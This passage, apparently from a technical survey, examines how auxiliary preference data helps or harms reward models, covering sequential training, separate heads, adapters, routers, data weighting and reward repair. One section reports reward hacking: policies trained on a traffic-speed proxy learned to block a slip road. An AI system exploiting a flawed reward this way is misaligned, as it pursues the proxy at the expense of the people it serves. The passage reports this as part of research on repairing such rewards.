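A network with two inputs can show the effect. Suppose the backbone computes one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and the head multiplies it by v. The correct rule is 2x₁ + 2x₂. The backbone starts with the right weights, b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the model only has to learn v = 2. But x₂ is zero in every training example. Starting from v = 0, gradient descent with small steps increases v and b₁ together until their product is 2, at v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60, and never changes b₂. The final model predicts 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which fits all the training data but is wrong whenever x₂ isn't zero.

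The remedy is to train the head alone first. In the example this gives v = 2 and no remaining error, so training the whole network afterwards changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues tested the remedy on image classifiers, using ten test sets that differed from the training images:

| What the training changes | Accuracy on images like the training set | Accuracy on different images |
|---|---|---|
| Head and backbone together | 85.1% | 59.3% |
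| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then both | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Stopping earlier did not solve the problem. Even when Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point and learning rate by accuracy on images unlike the training set, training the whole network together reached only 61.3%. This agrees with their proof that, in linear networks, the error stays above a certain level throughout training. But the harm requires good pretrained features and a large difference between training and test data. On the two test sets that closely resembled the training images, training the whole network together beat training only the head.

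Training on auxiliary and then gold preferences can distort the features twice. The auxiliary stage adapts them to auxiliary prompts and answers, and the gold stage adapts them again to a small gold set. In both stages, fitting the new head before unfreezing the backbone takes little compute and can help limit the distortion.

### Keeping the text-generation head

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, looked for the same distortion in reward models. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on comparisons from one large collection, Unified-Feedback, and tested it on that collection and two others.

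Their own method keeps the language model's original output head next to the new reward head, with both using the same features. The training loss is

total loss = (1 − α) × Bradley–Terry loss + α × text loss

where the text loss falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the preferred answer. The features must therefore remain useful for producing text. The weight α is only 0.01, and a value of 0.1 gave worse results on the other collections.

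| Comparisons | Training | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Head only | 62.2% | 68.8% | 67.6% |
| 8,000 | Whole model | 66.1% | 65.1% | 67.7% |
| 8,000 | Whole model with text loss | 69.0% | 71.9% | 69.8% |
| 400,000 | Head only | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| 400,000 | Whole model | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | Whole model with text loss | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

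With 8,000 comparisons, training the whole model lowered accuracy on HHH-Alignment by 3.7 points compared with training only the head, but made no difference on MT-Bench. With 40,000 or more, training the whole model gave better results on both. Distortion in these reward models was therefore mainly a problem with small datasets, so the gold stage needs care if there are few gold comparisons. The text loss also helped with large datasets, so it probably does more than prevent distortion.

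The method worked about as well when 400,000 passages from web pages, books and papers replaced the preferred answers. With only 40,000 passages, accuracy on HHH-Alignment was 74.5%, compared with 78.7% when the text came from the preference data.

### Learning from a weaker model's labels

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied an extreme kind of proxy preference. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. For the reward models behind ChatGPT, this usually recovered about 10% of the performance gap between the small model and a large model trained on correct labels.

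When the two models differed greatly in size, the large model's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once, because it had begun to copy the small model's mistakes. Stopping training when accuracy was highest recovered about another 5% of the gap, but finding that point required correct labels. Training first on the text of the conversations and answers, without the preference labels, recovered a further 10% to 20%.

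On ordinary language tasks, Burns and colleagues also tried a version of the auxiliary-first order. They trained the large model on the weak labels, froze its backbone, and fitted a new linear head to the correct ones:

| Backbone | Head | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original, frozen | Correct labels | 72% |
| Trained on weak labels, then frozen | Correct labels | 78% |
| Trained on correct labels | Correct labels | 82% |

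The weak labels improved the features despite many errors, but the two-stage method still scored four points below training the whole model on correct labels. A developer with enough gold data to train the whole model would have lost accuracy by using the two-stage method. With only a few hundred gold comparisons, training the whole model on them would probably do much worse, and training on auxiliary preferences first could help.

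### Testing on other preferences

The weak labels and the tests in those experiments came from the same tasks. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues also tested reward models on other datasets. They used three public datasets of helpfulness comparisons and three of harmlessness comparisons, and followed the same steps for each:

1. Train a weak teacher, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, on the original labels for half of the training data.
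2. Let the teacher estimate which answer is better in each pair of the other half.
3. Train a student with 8 billion parameters on the teacher's estimates.
4. Test the student on new comparisons from the same dataset and from the other two in its category.

These are the results for Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, a helpfulness dataset:

| Model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
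|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Student | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Student with Anchor | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Large model trained on original labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |

The student beat its teacher on HelpSteer3 but was barely better than guessing on Anthropic Helpful. Across all the datasets and both model families, students trained and tested on the same dataset scored on average 1.0 point below a large model trained on that dataset's original labels. The average gap grew to 6.4 points when students were trained on a different dataset from the one they were tested on. A large model trained on that different dataset's original labels still fell 5.2 points short. The weak labels therefore accounted for only about 1.2 points, and the choice of dataset mattered far more than the quality of its labels.

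Anchor is Le and colleagues' method for limiting changes to the features. It compares the student with a frozen copy of the original model and adds a penalty for moving away from it:

loss = preference loss + λ × [d(answer A) + d(answer B)]

d is the average squared difference between the two models' final-layer features over the tokens of an answer. The text loss of Yang, Ding and colleagues lets features move as long as they still predict text, while Anchor holds them near their original values. Anchor reduced the average gap due to weak labels from 1.2 points to 0.2, but could not remove the 5.2 points due to the difference between datasets. The weakest penalty that Le and colleagues tried, λ = 0.0001, worked best, so an even weaker one might do better.

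They give two pieces of evidence that feature drift contributed to the problem. First, the ordinary student's features generally moved further from the original model's than the Anchor student's did. But the strongest penalty kept the features closest and gave lower accuracy, so movement alone isn't harmful. Second, they froze several students and fitted a new head to each using HelpSteer3's original labels. On Anthropic Helpful, the new head reached 55.1% accuracy with the ordinary student's features and 60.0% with the Anchor student's.

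The second result shows that Anchor produced more useful features than ordinary training did. Le and colleagues did not fit a head to the original backbone, so we can't tell whether ordinary training made the original features worse. In a similar test by Burns and colleagues, training on weak labels improved the features, but the test data came from the same tasks as the weak labels. Le and colleagues also point out that their datasets differ in prompts, writing style and labelling rules, so drift may be only one cause. They stopped after the auxiliary stage, so we don't know how many gold comparisons would have repaired the damage.

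### Does training last give gold preferences the final say?

In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two objectives, one after the other, and tried both orders. They took the pairs of objectives from four datasets. They measured accuracy as the share of test pairs on which training strengthened the model's preference for the better answer, relative to the original model. An unchanged model scores 50%.

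Their main question was how much the model forgets of the first objective. But because they tested after each stage, their results also show how well the model learns an objective by itself and how well it learns the same objective after another one:

| Dataset | Objective | Trained alone | Trained second | Trained first, then the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | 66.1% | 57.8% | 55.4% |
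| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | 67.0% | 59.7% | 61.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | 66.0% | 59.8% | 57.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | 86.1% | 83.9% | 80.1% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | 67.3% | 58.7% | 57.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | 95.6% | 95.4% | 95.9% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | 82.4% | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Following instructions | 85.1% | 87.9% | 87.8% |

A drop from the "trained alone" column to the last column indicates forgetting. It affected both objectives in HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2, and helpfulness in PKU-SafeRLHF. Harmlessness in PKU-SafeRLHF stayed the same, probably because its labels are consistent. Both UltraFeedback objectives improved, which is positive transfer. These two objectives overlap heavily, since training on instruction following alone had already brought honesty to 84.3%.

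The "trained second" column matters more for a developer who trains on the gold data last. Subtracting "trained alone" from it gives the transfer gain from training on auxiliary preferences first. This gain was about +3 points for the two UltraFeedback objectives, close to zero for harmlessness in PKU-SafeRLHF, and between −2 and −9 points for the other five objectives. Objectives usually scored higher when trained second than when trained first, but often by only two or three points.

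These results may overstate the danger for reward models. Bhandari and colleagues measured DPO's progress in each stage relative to the model at the start of that stage, so every gold pair began with a score difference of zero, even if the first stage had taught the model to prefer the wrong answer. A reward model's Bradley–Terry loss uses the actual scores, so a pair that the auxiliary stage got badly wrong produces a larger gradient than other pairs. The experiments also used only one pass over the data and one random seed. When performance was measured by the average size of the preference instead, coherence and PKU-SafeRLHF's helpfulness did better when trained second than when trained alone.

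Bhandari and colleagues also measured the angle between the two objectives' gradients during the second stage. The gradients were almost perpendicular in all eight runs, with angles between 88.4° and 90.4°. They conclude that directly opposed gradients are probably not the main cause of forgetting. However, the angles were just as close to 90° for UltraFeedback, where training on one objective clearly improved the other. Small-batch gradients are noisy, and in a model with 84 million trainable parameters this noise pushes measured angles towards 90°. The measurement may therefore have failed to detect conflict, just as it failed to detect agreement on UltraFeedback.

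### Sequential or joint training

Neither Askell and colleagues nor Bhandari and colleagues trained a joint model for comparison, so their results don't show which method a developer should choose. Two studies outside reward modelling compared joint and sequential training, with opposite results. In Kang's alloy experiments, training the backbone on resistivity first and fitting the hardness head afterwards worked much better than joint training. In the supervised language-model experiments of Zhu, Jin and colleagues, joint training was safer, and training on one task after another was harmful. But forgetting an early task isn't a problem in itself if the developer only needs the last one.

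Training on auxiliary preferences first makes most sense when the auxiliary data far outnumbers the gold data and contradicts it on points that the gold comparisons cover. A final gold stage can then correct what the model learned on those points, whereas a single-head model trained on both sources together has to compromise. If the gold set is too small to cover the disputed points, neither method is safe, because both leave the model with the auxiliary preferences there. If the sources mostly agree, the order probably matters less than tuning.

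Sequential training is also easier to tune. In joint training, every new value of λ requires another run through the auxiliary data. In sequential training, the developer trains on the auxiliary data once and can then try many stopping points, learning rates and choices of frozen layers in short runs on the gold set.

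## Does giving each preference source its own parameters prevent the harm?

Besides training on the sources one after another, a developer can separate them by giving each source some parameters that the others don't train. These can range from a head to a whole reward model.

Auxiliary comparisons can change a gold score only by changing something that the score depends on. If a developer freezes the backbone and trains one head on gold comparisons and another on auxiliary ones, the gold head comes out exactly as it would have done alone. The auxiliary data can't harm it, but can't help it either. To gain anything from auxiliary data, a design has to leave some connection between the sources, and harm can travel along the same connection. The table lists the main options, roughly from most to least shared:

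| Design | Label conflict | Feature drift | Benefit given up | Score for a new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared backbone, one head per source | Removed | Possible | Auxiliary labels no longer train the gold head | Gold head |
| Shared lower layers, several experts and a router | Removed only where the input shows which standard applies | Possible | Each expert learns mostly from part of the data | Mixture set by the router |
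| Frozen backbone, one small adapter per source | Removed if each source keeps its own adapter | Only in parts the adapters share | Transfer outside those parts | Gold adapter, or a merged one |
| Frozen proxy reward plus a learned correction | Gold labels prevail where there are enough of them | None, if the correction has its own features | Use of the proxy's features | Sum of the two |
| Separate models | Removed | Removed | All transfer | Gold model |

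A new answer has no source label, so the developer has to decide how to score it. If the gold preferences define the target everywhere, the developer can use the gold head for every answer. But if different standards apply to different prompts or users, the developer needs a rule for combining the scores, such as taking the average or the lowest, or a router that picks a head based on the input.

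### One head for quality and one for length

*ODIN* (2024) is the clearest example of separate heads in a reward model. Raters often prefer longer answers, so a reward model learns to reward length for its own sake. *ODIN* describes a model with two linear heads on the same features, one for quality and one for length. Both heads learn from the same comparisons. The second training signal is each answer's token count, which requires no rater.

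Write q for the quality score and ℓ for the length score. The training loss has three parts:

- **Ranking loss.** This is the Bradley–Terry loss on the total score, q + ℓ.
- **Length loss.** This is |correlation of q with length| − (correlation of ℓ with length). Its lowest value is −1, when q is unrelated to length and ℓ follows it perfectly.
- **Orthogonality loss.** This is the absolute inner product of the two heads' weights, which is zero when they are at right angles.

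The total is

loss = ranking loss + λ_L × (length loss on preferred answers + length loss on rejected answers) + λ_O × orthogonality loss

with both weights set to 1. Setting all the quality head's weights to zero would satisfy the last two parts trivially, so the method fixes the scale of each head's weights. After training, the developer discards the length head.

The experiment used about 22,000 comparisons of chatbot answers and a 7-billion-parameter model. In the test set, raters had preferred the longer answer in 66% of pairs:

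| Reward model | Accuracy, all pairs | Preferred answer is longer | Preferred answer is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single head | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN's quality head | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, but the quality head was still wrong in most pairs where the better answer was shorter. The accuracies imply that it scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the single head.

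The length loss may explain how both results can be true. It measures the correlation between score and length across answers to many prompts, separately for preferred and rejected answers, but doesn't compare the lengths of the two answers in a pair. Scores can therefore be uncorrelated with length in each group and still be higher for the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

Even partial separation helped. When GPT-4 compared language models whose answers had similar average lengths, those trained on the quality head generally did better than those trained on an ordinary reward model, except at the shortest lengths. But the method requires developers to measure each unwanted influence. Length is easy to count, whereas a developer who suspects that crowd workers reward friendliness would first need a way to measure friendliness.

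Using two heads also doesn't protect the shared backbone from the auxiliary data. In the FashionMNIST experiment of Mueller and colleagues, an auxiliary task with shuffled labels hurt performance on the target task even though each task had its own head.

### Shared scoring rules for small groups

In ODIN, the heads keep an unwanted signal out of the final score. Heads can also let a group with few comparisons borrow from a larger one. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, give group u the score

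score = φ · (B w_u)

where φ is the list of features for a prompt and answer, B is a matrix that all groups share, and w_u is a short list of non-negative weights that add up to one. Each column of B works as a scoring rule, and w_u sets how much the group relies on each rule. For example, one column might reward brevity and another a positive tone. A majority that cares only about brevity would have the weights (1, 0), and a minority that cares mostly about tone might have (0.3, 0.7). Everyone's comparisons train the brevity column, so the minority's few comparisons have less to teach.

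The method assumes the developer knows each rater's group. The baseline, MaxMin-RLHF, trains a separate reward model for each group. Both methods then train a language model to maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off, which also determines which score to use.

Mukherjee and colleagues simulated two groups on two tasks. In writing film reviews, the majority wanted short reviews and the minority wanted positive ones that were also short. In solving mathematics problems, both groups gave 20% of the weight to a correct answer. The majority gave the rest to brevity and the minority gave it to step-by-step explanation. The table shows the minority's average score for the language model's answers:

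| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared rules | Mathematics, separate models | Mathematics, shared rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Training on the true rewards gave 0.808 for reviews and 0.415 for mathematics.

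If we treat the minority's preferences as gold, the separate model is a gold-only baseline and the difference between the columns is the transfer gain. For reviews, where the groups agree about brevity, the gain is always positive. For mathematics, where they want opposite styles, the gain is positive for the smallest minorities but negative for those of 15% or more. The linear model predicts this pattern as a target's own data grows.

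The reversal may be due to chance differences between training runs. The separate mathematics model got worse when the minority's share rose from 1% to 5%, even though it had five times as much data, so these differences may be larger than the gaps of 0.04 and 0.03 at the bottom of the table.

Mukherjee and colleagues also state a bound on each group's error that shrinks as the total number of comparisons from all groups grows. As stated, the bound can't hold for very small groups, because if a group supplied no comparisons, nothing would determine its weights w_u, however much data the others supplied. The review experiment also used two scoring rules for two groups, so each group could have its own rule. In a linear model with fixed features, a backbone like this transfers nothing between groups at the exact minimum of the loss. The measured gains therefore probably come from changes to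 the underlying features or from training that stops before the minimum.

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a method that trains shared features on everyone's comparisons, so that each rater's own comparisons must suffice only to fit a short list of weights. For a new rater, the method freezes the features and fits only the weights. As in the theory of diverse auxiliary tasks, the existing raters' preferences must together depend on every feature. If individual raters have too few comparisons to fit even the weights, Park and colleagues group them into clusters and train one reward model for each cluster. Larger clusters reduce the noise in the estimates but fit each member less closely. A developer with very few labels from physicians could apply the same idea by letting physicians and medical students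 share a head.

### Experts and routers

A network can also divide the work among parallel subnetworks, called experts, and use a router to weight their outputs. Multi-task versions of this design come from recommender systems, where one network may predict whether a viewer will click on a video, finish it and like it. In the multi-gate mixture-of-experts, which Google researchers introduced in 2018, all tasks share the experts, but each task has its own router, called a gate. Progressive layered extraction, which Tencent researchers introduced in 2020, also reserves some experts for each task and stacks several such layers. In both designs, each prediction is for a known task. A reward model could likewise give the gold source its own gate and some experts of its own.

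PrefMoE, the reward model for simulated robots by Yuan and colleagues, has no source labels to work with. Shared layers first process the robot's states and actions. Four experts then combine the two in different ways, and each produces a score. The router reads the shared features and assigns the experts weights g₁ to g₄, which add up to one:

score = g₁ × score₁ + g₂ × score₂ + g₃ × score₃ + g₄ × score₄

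A load-balancing loss penalises the squared difference between each expert's average weight and one quarter. Without it, the router sent everything to a single expert within 1,000 passes over the data.

Using four experts raised the trained robots' average score on six movement tasks from 77.4 to 84.3 when 100 crowd workers supplied the labels. On five manipulation tasks, where only ten people supplied the labels, the average rose from 73.4 to 74.6, but the score for opening a door fell from 80.8 to 74.7.

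Four experts have more parameters than one, so the improvement could come from size alone. Another experiment makes this less likely. Yuan and colleagues varied the number of crowd workers from 10 to 100 while keeping the number of comparisons the same. The advantage of four experts was negligible with 10 workers and large with 100, although the size difference was the same. The extra parameters therefore helped mainly when the raters were diverse.

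It is less clear that the experts learned different raters' standards. When Yuan and colleagues reversed extra labels at random, each additional 10% lowered the single expert's performance by about 6.8 points and the four experts' performance by about 3.4. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the router can direct corrupted comparisons to a general-purpose expert. But the router's only input is the robot's movements, so it can't distinguish a reversed label from a correct one. A simpler explanation is that averaging several experts reduces the effect of noise, as it does in any ensemble.

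For the same reason, the router can't help when physicians and crowd workers contradict each other on the same pair. The experts can separate the two groups only to the extent that the groups label recognisably different material.

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, apply a similar idea to language models, but add a stage that could use gold data. Their model has several heads and a router that reads only the prompt, so both answers in a pair get the same weights. It averages the heads' probabilities instead of their scores:

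P(A beats B) = Σ (weight of head k for this prompt) × σ(head k's score of A − head k's score of B)

The first stage trains the heads and the router on pooled comparisons without source labels. The heads may settle on different standards, but nothing marks one of them as gold. The second stage keeps the heads fixed and adjusts the router with a small number of comparisons that come with some context, such as a user's instructions. For each comparison, the target weights follow the rule

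new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−head's loss / τ)

where τ controls the size of the change. Suppose two heads start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2 on a comparison. With τ = 1, their new weights are 0.73 and 0.27.

Shen and colleagues designed this stage for personalisation and report that the full method matches fully supervised methods. A developer could instead use gold comparisons to find the mixture of heads that best predicts gold labels, which takes far fewer examples than training a reward model. This works only if the gold standard is close to some mixture of what the heads have learned. For example, if every head ignores dosages, any mixture of them will too.

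Routers can also choose the wrong experts. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) compares the routes chosen in four language models with alternatives that use the same amount of computation. The routers chose well on tokens that the models predicted confidently, but on the uncertain tokens that matter most in hard reasoning, their choices were uninformative and better routes existed. One cause is that training evaluates only the route taken. PrefMoE and MiCRo avoid this problem because every expert or head contributes to every prediction, but neither has a direct signal for which expert or head is right on a disputed prompt.

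### Low-rank adapters

An adapter is a small trainable part added to a frozen network. In the low-rank version, the developer leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains a correction BA, where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the correction has about 66,000 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in W.

Giving each source its own adapter and head prevents both kinds of harm. But if the adapters are entirely independent, they amount to separate models that take up little memory, and the gold adapter learns nothing from the auxiliary data.

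In *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reconnect the raters' models by using the same B for everyone and giving each rater their own second factor. In the example, five raters would need about 197,000 parameters instead of 328,000. More importantly, everyone's comparisons help determine the directions in which the weights can change, so in theory each rater needs to provide fewer comparisons.

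Sharing B introduces bias. If a rater's true preferences require a change that B can't express, more data won't provide it. Liu and colleagues' bound includes a term for this missing change, which grows as the raters become more diverse and disappears if the shared directions cover everyone. On five raters' comparisons of summaries, their method reached 74.65% accuracy with Llama-3 8B, against 73.25% for the best earlier method. With GPT-J, an older model, the figures were 66.93% and 66.13%.

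Another method, CRLoMTL, keeps a full adapter for each task and merges them repeatedly during training. Agiza, Shaffee and colleagues (2026), in *CRLoMTL*, developed it for image tasks. Each batch goes through these steps:

1. For each task in turn, update only that task's adapter, using only that task's loss.
2. Stack the A matrices of all the adapters and use a singular value decomposition to find the leading directions they have in common.
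3. Keep the part of each adapter's correction that lies along those directions, and average the results into one merged adapter.
4. Run all tasks with the merged adapter, and use their total loss to update every task's adapter.

After training, the developer adds the merged adapter to the backbone's weights. The final model is the same size as one from ordinary joint training, and new inputs don't require choosing an adapter.

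The main test covered four tasks: labelling objects, labelling parts of the human body, finding the most prominent object and estimating surface directions. Compared with training each task separately, the average result improved by 2.77% with CRLoMTL, 2.46% with PCGrad and 2.23% with ordinary joint training. It was 0.60% worse with a single adapter shared by all tasks.

Most of the improvement over the shared adapter came from giving each task its own adapter. Averaging the separate adapters gave 2.50%, so selecting the common directions added only 0.27 points. The shared adapter also had fewer trainable parameters, but capacity probably doesn't explain the difference, because changing the rank from 4 to 64 altered CRLoMTL's result by less than 0.1 points.

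Despite the gains in the average, labelling body parts showed negative transfer. This task scored 61.9 when trained alone, 60.2 with ordinary joint training and 60.4 with CRLoMTL. All 15 joint methods in the comparison scored below separate training. If this were the gold task, a developer would lose accuracy by using any of them.

Agiza and colleagues varied the degree of separation in a test with 40 facial attributes. Seven adapters, each shared by a group of similar attributes, improved the average by 3.50%, while 40 individual adapters improved it by 4.31% but required more computation. None of these experiments used preference data. All tasks also had labels for the same images, so no task's labels were scarce in the way that gold preferences are.

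### Correcting a frozen proxy reward

The designs so far train on auxiliary and gold data together, or could do so. A developer can instead treat a finished proxy reward as fixed and use the gold comparisons only to learn what is wrong with it:

reward = proxy reward + correction

The proxy labels then no longer compete with the gold ones during training. If the proxy is mostly right, the correction may be much simpler than the whole reward, so the model could learn the correction from fewer gold comparisons.

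Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call their version preference-based reward repair. With g for the correction, the loss is the Bradley–Terry loss on the corrected reward plus two penalties:

λ₁ × average of [g(A)² + g(B)²], over pairs that the proxy ranks correctly

λ₂ × average of g(preferred option)², over pairs that the proxy ranks wrongly

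The λ₁ penalty discourages changes where the proxy already agrees with the rater. The λ₂ penalty favours correcting a wrong ranking by lowering the rejected option's reward rather than raising the preferred option's, which suits proxies that reward bad behaviour too highly. For example, if the proxy gives the preferred option 1 and the rejected one 3, either adding 3 to the preferred option or subtracting 3 from the rejected one would correct the ranking by the same amount, and the penalty favours the subtraction. Both penalties fade over successive rounds, so the correction can take another form if the data requires it.

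The method also selects which comparisons to collect. Each round, it trains a policy on the current reward and collects comparisons between that policy's behaviour and a reference policy's. The comparisons therefore concentrate on behaviour that the current reward encourages, including any that exploits its errors.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this in four simulated control problems with hand-written proxy rewards. In one, the proxy rewarded the average speed of traffic, and self-driving cars learned to block a slip road so that other vehicles couldn't join the motorway. The others involved pandemic lockdown rules, insulin doses and a small grid world. After two rounds of repair, the method beat every alternative in three of the problems and matched the best alternative in traffic control. By the end, it had matched or beaten every alternative in all four. One alternative learned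 a reward from preferences alone, so the proxy provided a positive transfer gain, measured by the resulting policies' performance on the true reward.

Adding a correction was not enough by itself. A rival method that also learned an additive correction, but used the ordinary preference loss and picked the comparisons it was most uncertain about, did worse than the repair method. Adding the new penalties to the rival method closed the gap only in traffic control, and removing them from the repair method made its results lower and less stable in all four problems. The experiments used three random seeds and labels simulated from the true reward.

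For a language model's reward model, the proxy could be a network trained on crowd workers' comparisons, and the correction could be a smaller network. Gold comparisons would override the proxy where they are plentiful. Elsewhere the correction would tend to stay small, leaving the proxy's errors in place. A proxy that reverses every gold judgement would be a particularly bad starting point, because the correction would have to learn minus twice the proxy reward. Multiplying the proxy reward by a trainable number, which could become negative, would remove this weakness. A separate gold head could also make good use of features learned from the reversed preferences.

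### Separate models and fair comparisons

With separate models and separate data, the gold model is the gold-only baseline, so its transfer gain is zero by definition. That makes it the right choice if every form of sharing does harm. When gold data is scarce, however, it gives up useful transfer from the auxiliary data, as the results for minorities of 1% to 10% suggest. Meta's separate models for *Llama 2* were not fully separate, because each also trained on the other objective's data.

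The designs being compared often differ in network size as well as in which parameters the preference sources share. Standley and colleagues' image experiments showed that the size of the baseline can strongly affect the result.

The two reward models in the ODIN comparison are almost exactly the same size. Both use the same 7-billion-parameter network, and the length head adds only one weight per feature during training. Agiza and colleagues report that their merged model has 29.5 million parameters, the same as the model from ordinary joint training, and that their four single-task models have about 28 million each, so a smaller network doesn't explain the loss on body parts. Mukherjee and colleagues use the same type of backbone for their shared and separate reward models, and add a small layer to the shared one.

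PrefMoE's main comparison does not hold model size fixed, since each expert adds parameters. A useful control would keep all four experts but always weight them equally. This model would still benefit from averaging but could not send different inputs to different experts. If it did as well as PrefMoE, the router would not be contributing anything.

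## Can weighting or selecting the auxiliary data prevent the harm?

A developer can keep both sources in one model and control how much the auxiliary comparisons count. The simplest control is λ, the weight on the auxiliary loss. The developer trains with several values of λ, including zero, and keeps the model that does best on held-out gold comparisons. Since λ = 0 is the gold-only baseline, the chosen model can be worse than the baseline only if the held-out measurement was misleading.

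Tuning λ, the weight on the auxiliary data, prevents weak negative transfer. When negative transfer is strong, the best λ is zero, which avoids the harm only by discarding the auxiliary data.

A source may also contain both useful and harmful comparisons. For example, the language model usually agrees with physicians, but rarely does when the shorter answer is better. A λ small enough to suppress the effect of its mistakes on those pairs also suppresses most of what the reward model could learn from its labels on the others. With more weights, the developer could treat different kinds of pairs differently, but would have to learn all the weights from the same few gold comparisons.

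### ForkMerge

ForkMerge, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2023, adjusts λ during training instead of fixing it in advance. It repeats four steps:

1. Copy the current model into two branches.
2. Train one branch on the target task alone and the other on the target and auxiliary tasks together, for the same number of steps.
3. Average the two branches' parameters, with a share 1 − λ for the first and λ for the second, and search for the λ that performs best on target validation data.
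4. Continue from the averaged model.

Averaging parameters works as a substitute for retraining because of a simple identity. Write θ for the parameters, η for the step size, and g and a for the target and auxiliary gradients. After one step,

θ − η(g + λa) = (1 − λ)(θ − ηg) + λ(θ − η(g + a))

The left side is a step with auxiliary weight λ, and the right side is an average of the two branches. The identity is exact for one step and approximate for many, so two branches are enough to test any λ between 0 and 1. If the auxiliary task did only harm in a round, the search can undo the harm by choosing λ = 0.

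On the six visual styles of DomainNet, ForkMerge matched or beat target-only training on every style:

| Training | Paintings | Doodles | Average of six styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 71.8% | 73.0% | 69.8% |
| All styles, equal weights | 67.2% | 50.8% | 63.0% |
| All styles, then the target | 72.7% | 73.0% | 70.4% |
| ForkMerge | 73.5% | 73.0% | 71.1% |

ForkMerge only tied with the baseline on doodles, as one would expect under strong negative transfer. Training on all the data and then on the target also avoided the harm and achieved almost half of ForkMerge's average gain.

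Much of ForkMerge's advantage over equal weights may come from tuning the weights. In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues trained image classifiers with at most a few thousand labels and added tasks that needed no labels, such as recognising how far an image had been rotated. On CIFAR-10, the error was 15.7% with equal weights, 13.8% with the best fixed weights from a grid search and 13.1% with ForkMerge. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the errors were 7.83%, 6.07% and 5.49%. On both datasets, the grid search gave about three quarters of ForkMerge's improvement over equal weights.

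Jiang and colleagues also had a large validation set for DomainNet. They set aside half of the original test images to choose λ, and a developer with a few thousand gold comparisons doesn't have that much data to spare.

Other methods learn one weight per source. *αVIL* (Kourdis, Gordon-Hall and Gorinski, 2024) trains on each task separately from the same starting point and records how the parameters change. It then searches for the weighted sum of these changes that gives the lowest loss on target validation data. In a test with two overlapping handwritten digits, average accuracy on the first digit was 96.44% when the model was trained on that digit alone, 95.92% with ordinary joint training and 96.56% with αVIL. In the run plotted in the paper, αVIL had almost excluded the auxiliary digit by the end. For reward models, *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) learns a weight for each training dataset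 from several validation sets at once.

### A weight for every comparison

Driss and colleagues go further and give every comparison its own weight. Training minimises

Σ wᵢ × (Bradley–Terry loss on comparison i)

and the weights wᵢ should be those that give the trained model the lowest loss on a small trusted target set. Trying out different weights for 155,000 comparisons is impossible, so they use metagradients. A metagradient is the derivative of the target loss after training with respect to each weight used during training. It estimates how the final result would change if one comparison had counted slightly more. All weights start at 1, and each update is

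new wᵢ = max(0, old wᵢ − step size × metagradient for wᵢ)

If training consisted of a single step, the metagradient for comparison i would be −η times the inner product of that comparison's gradient and the target gradient. The method would then raise the weight of comparisons whose gradients align with the target gradient and lower the weight of those whose gradients oppose it. Over more steps, the metagradient also includes how later training alters the effect of a weight change, for example by amplifying or cancelling it.

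Calculating this derivative means working backwards through every training step, and storing the model's state at each step would take far too much space. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) solves this with an algorithm called REPLAY, which saves a few checkpoints and reruns the training between them whenever it needs a missing state. For 1,000 steps repeatedly divided into tenths, it holds roughly 30 states instead of 1,000 and runs the equivalent of four trainings. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes the computation required as comparable to that of training itself. Engstrom and colleagues also found that metagradients of standard training procedures were often infinite or useless, so they modified the procedures to make the final model respond more smoothly to changes in the weights.

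Even so, one metagradient per complete training run would be slow. Driss and colleagues use three shortcuts:

- **Segments.** They usually divide a run into ten segments and update the weights after each one, looking only at the target loss at the end of that segment.
- **A weighting rule.** Instead of learning a separate number for each comparison, they can learn a formula that computes the weight from a numerical summary of the prompt and both answers. It has 4,609 parameters however large the dataset is, and it can weight comparisons that arrive later.
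- **A small stand-in model.** They learn the weights on a model with half a billion parameters and reuse them to train larger ones.

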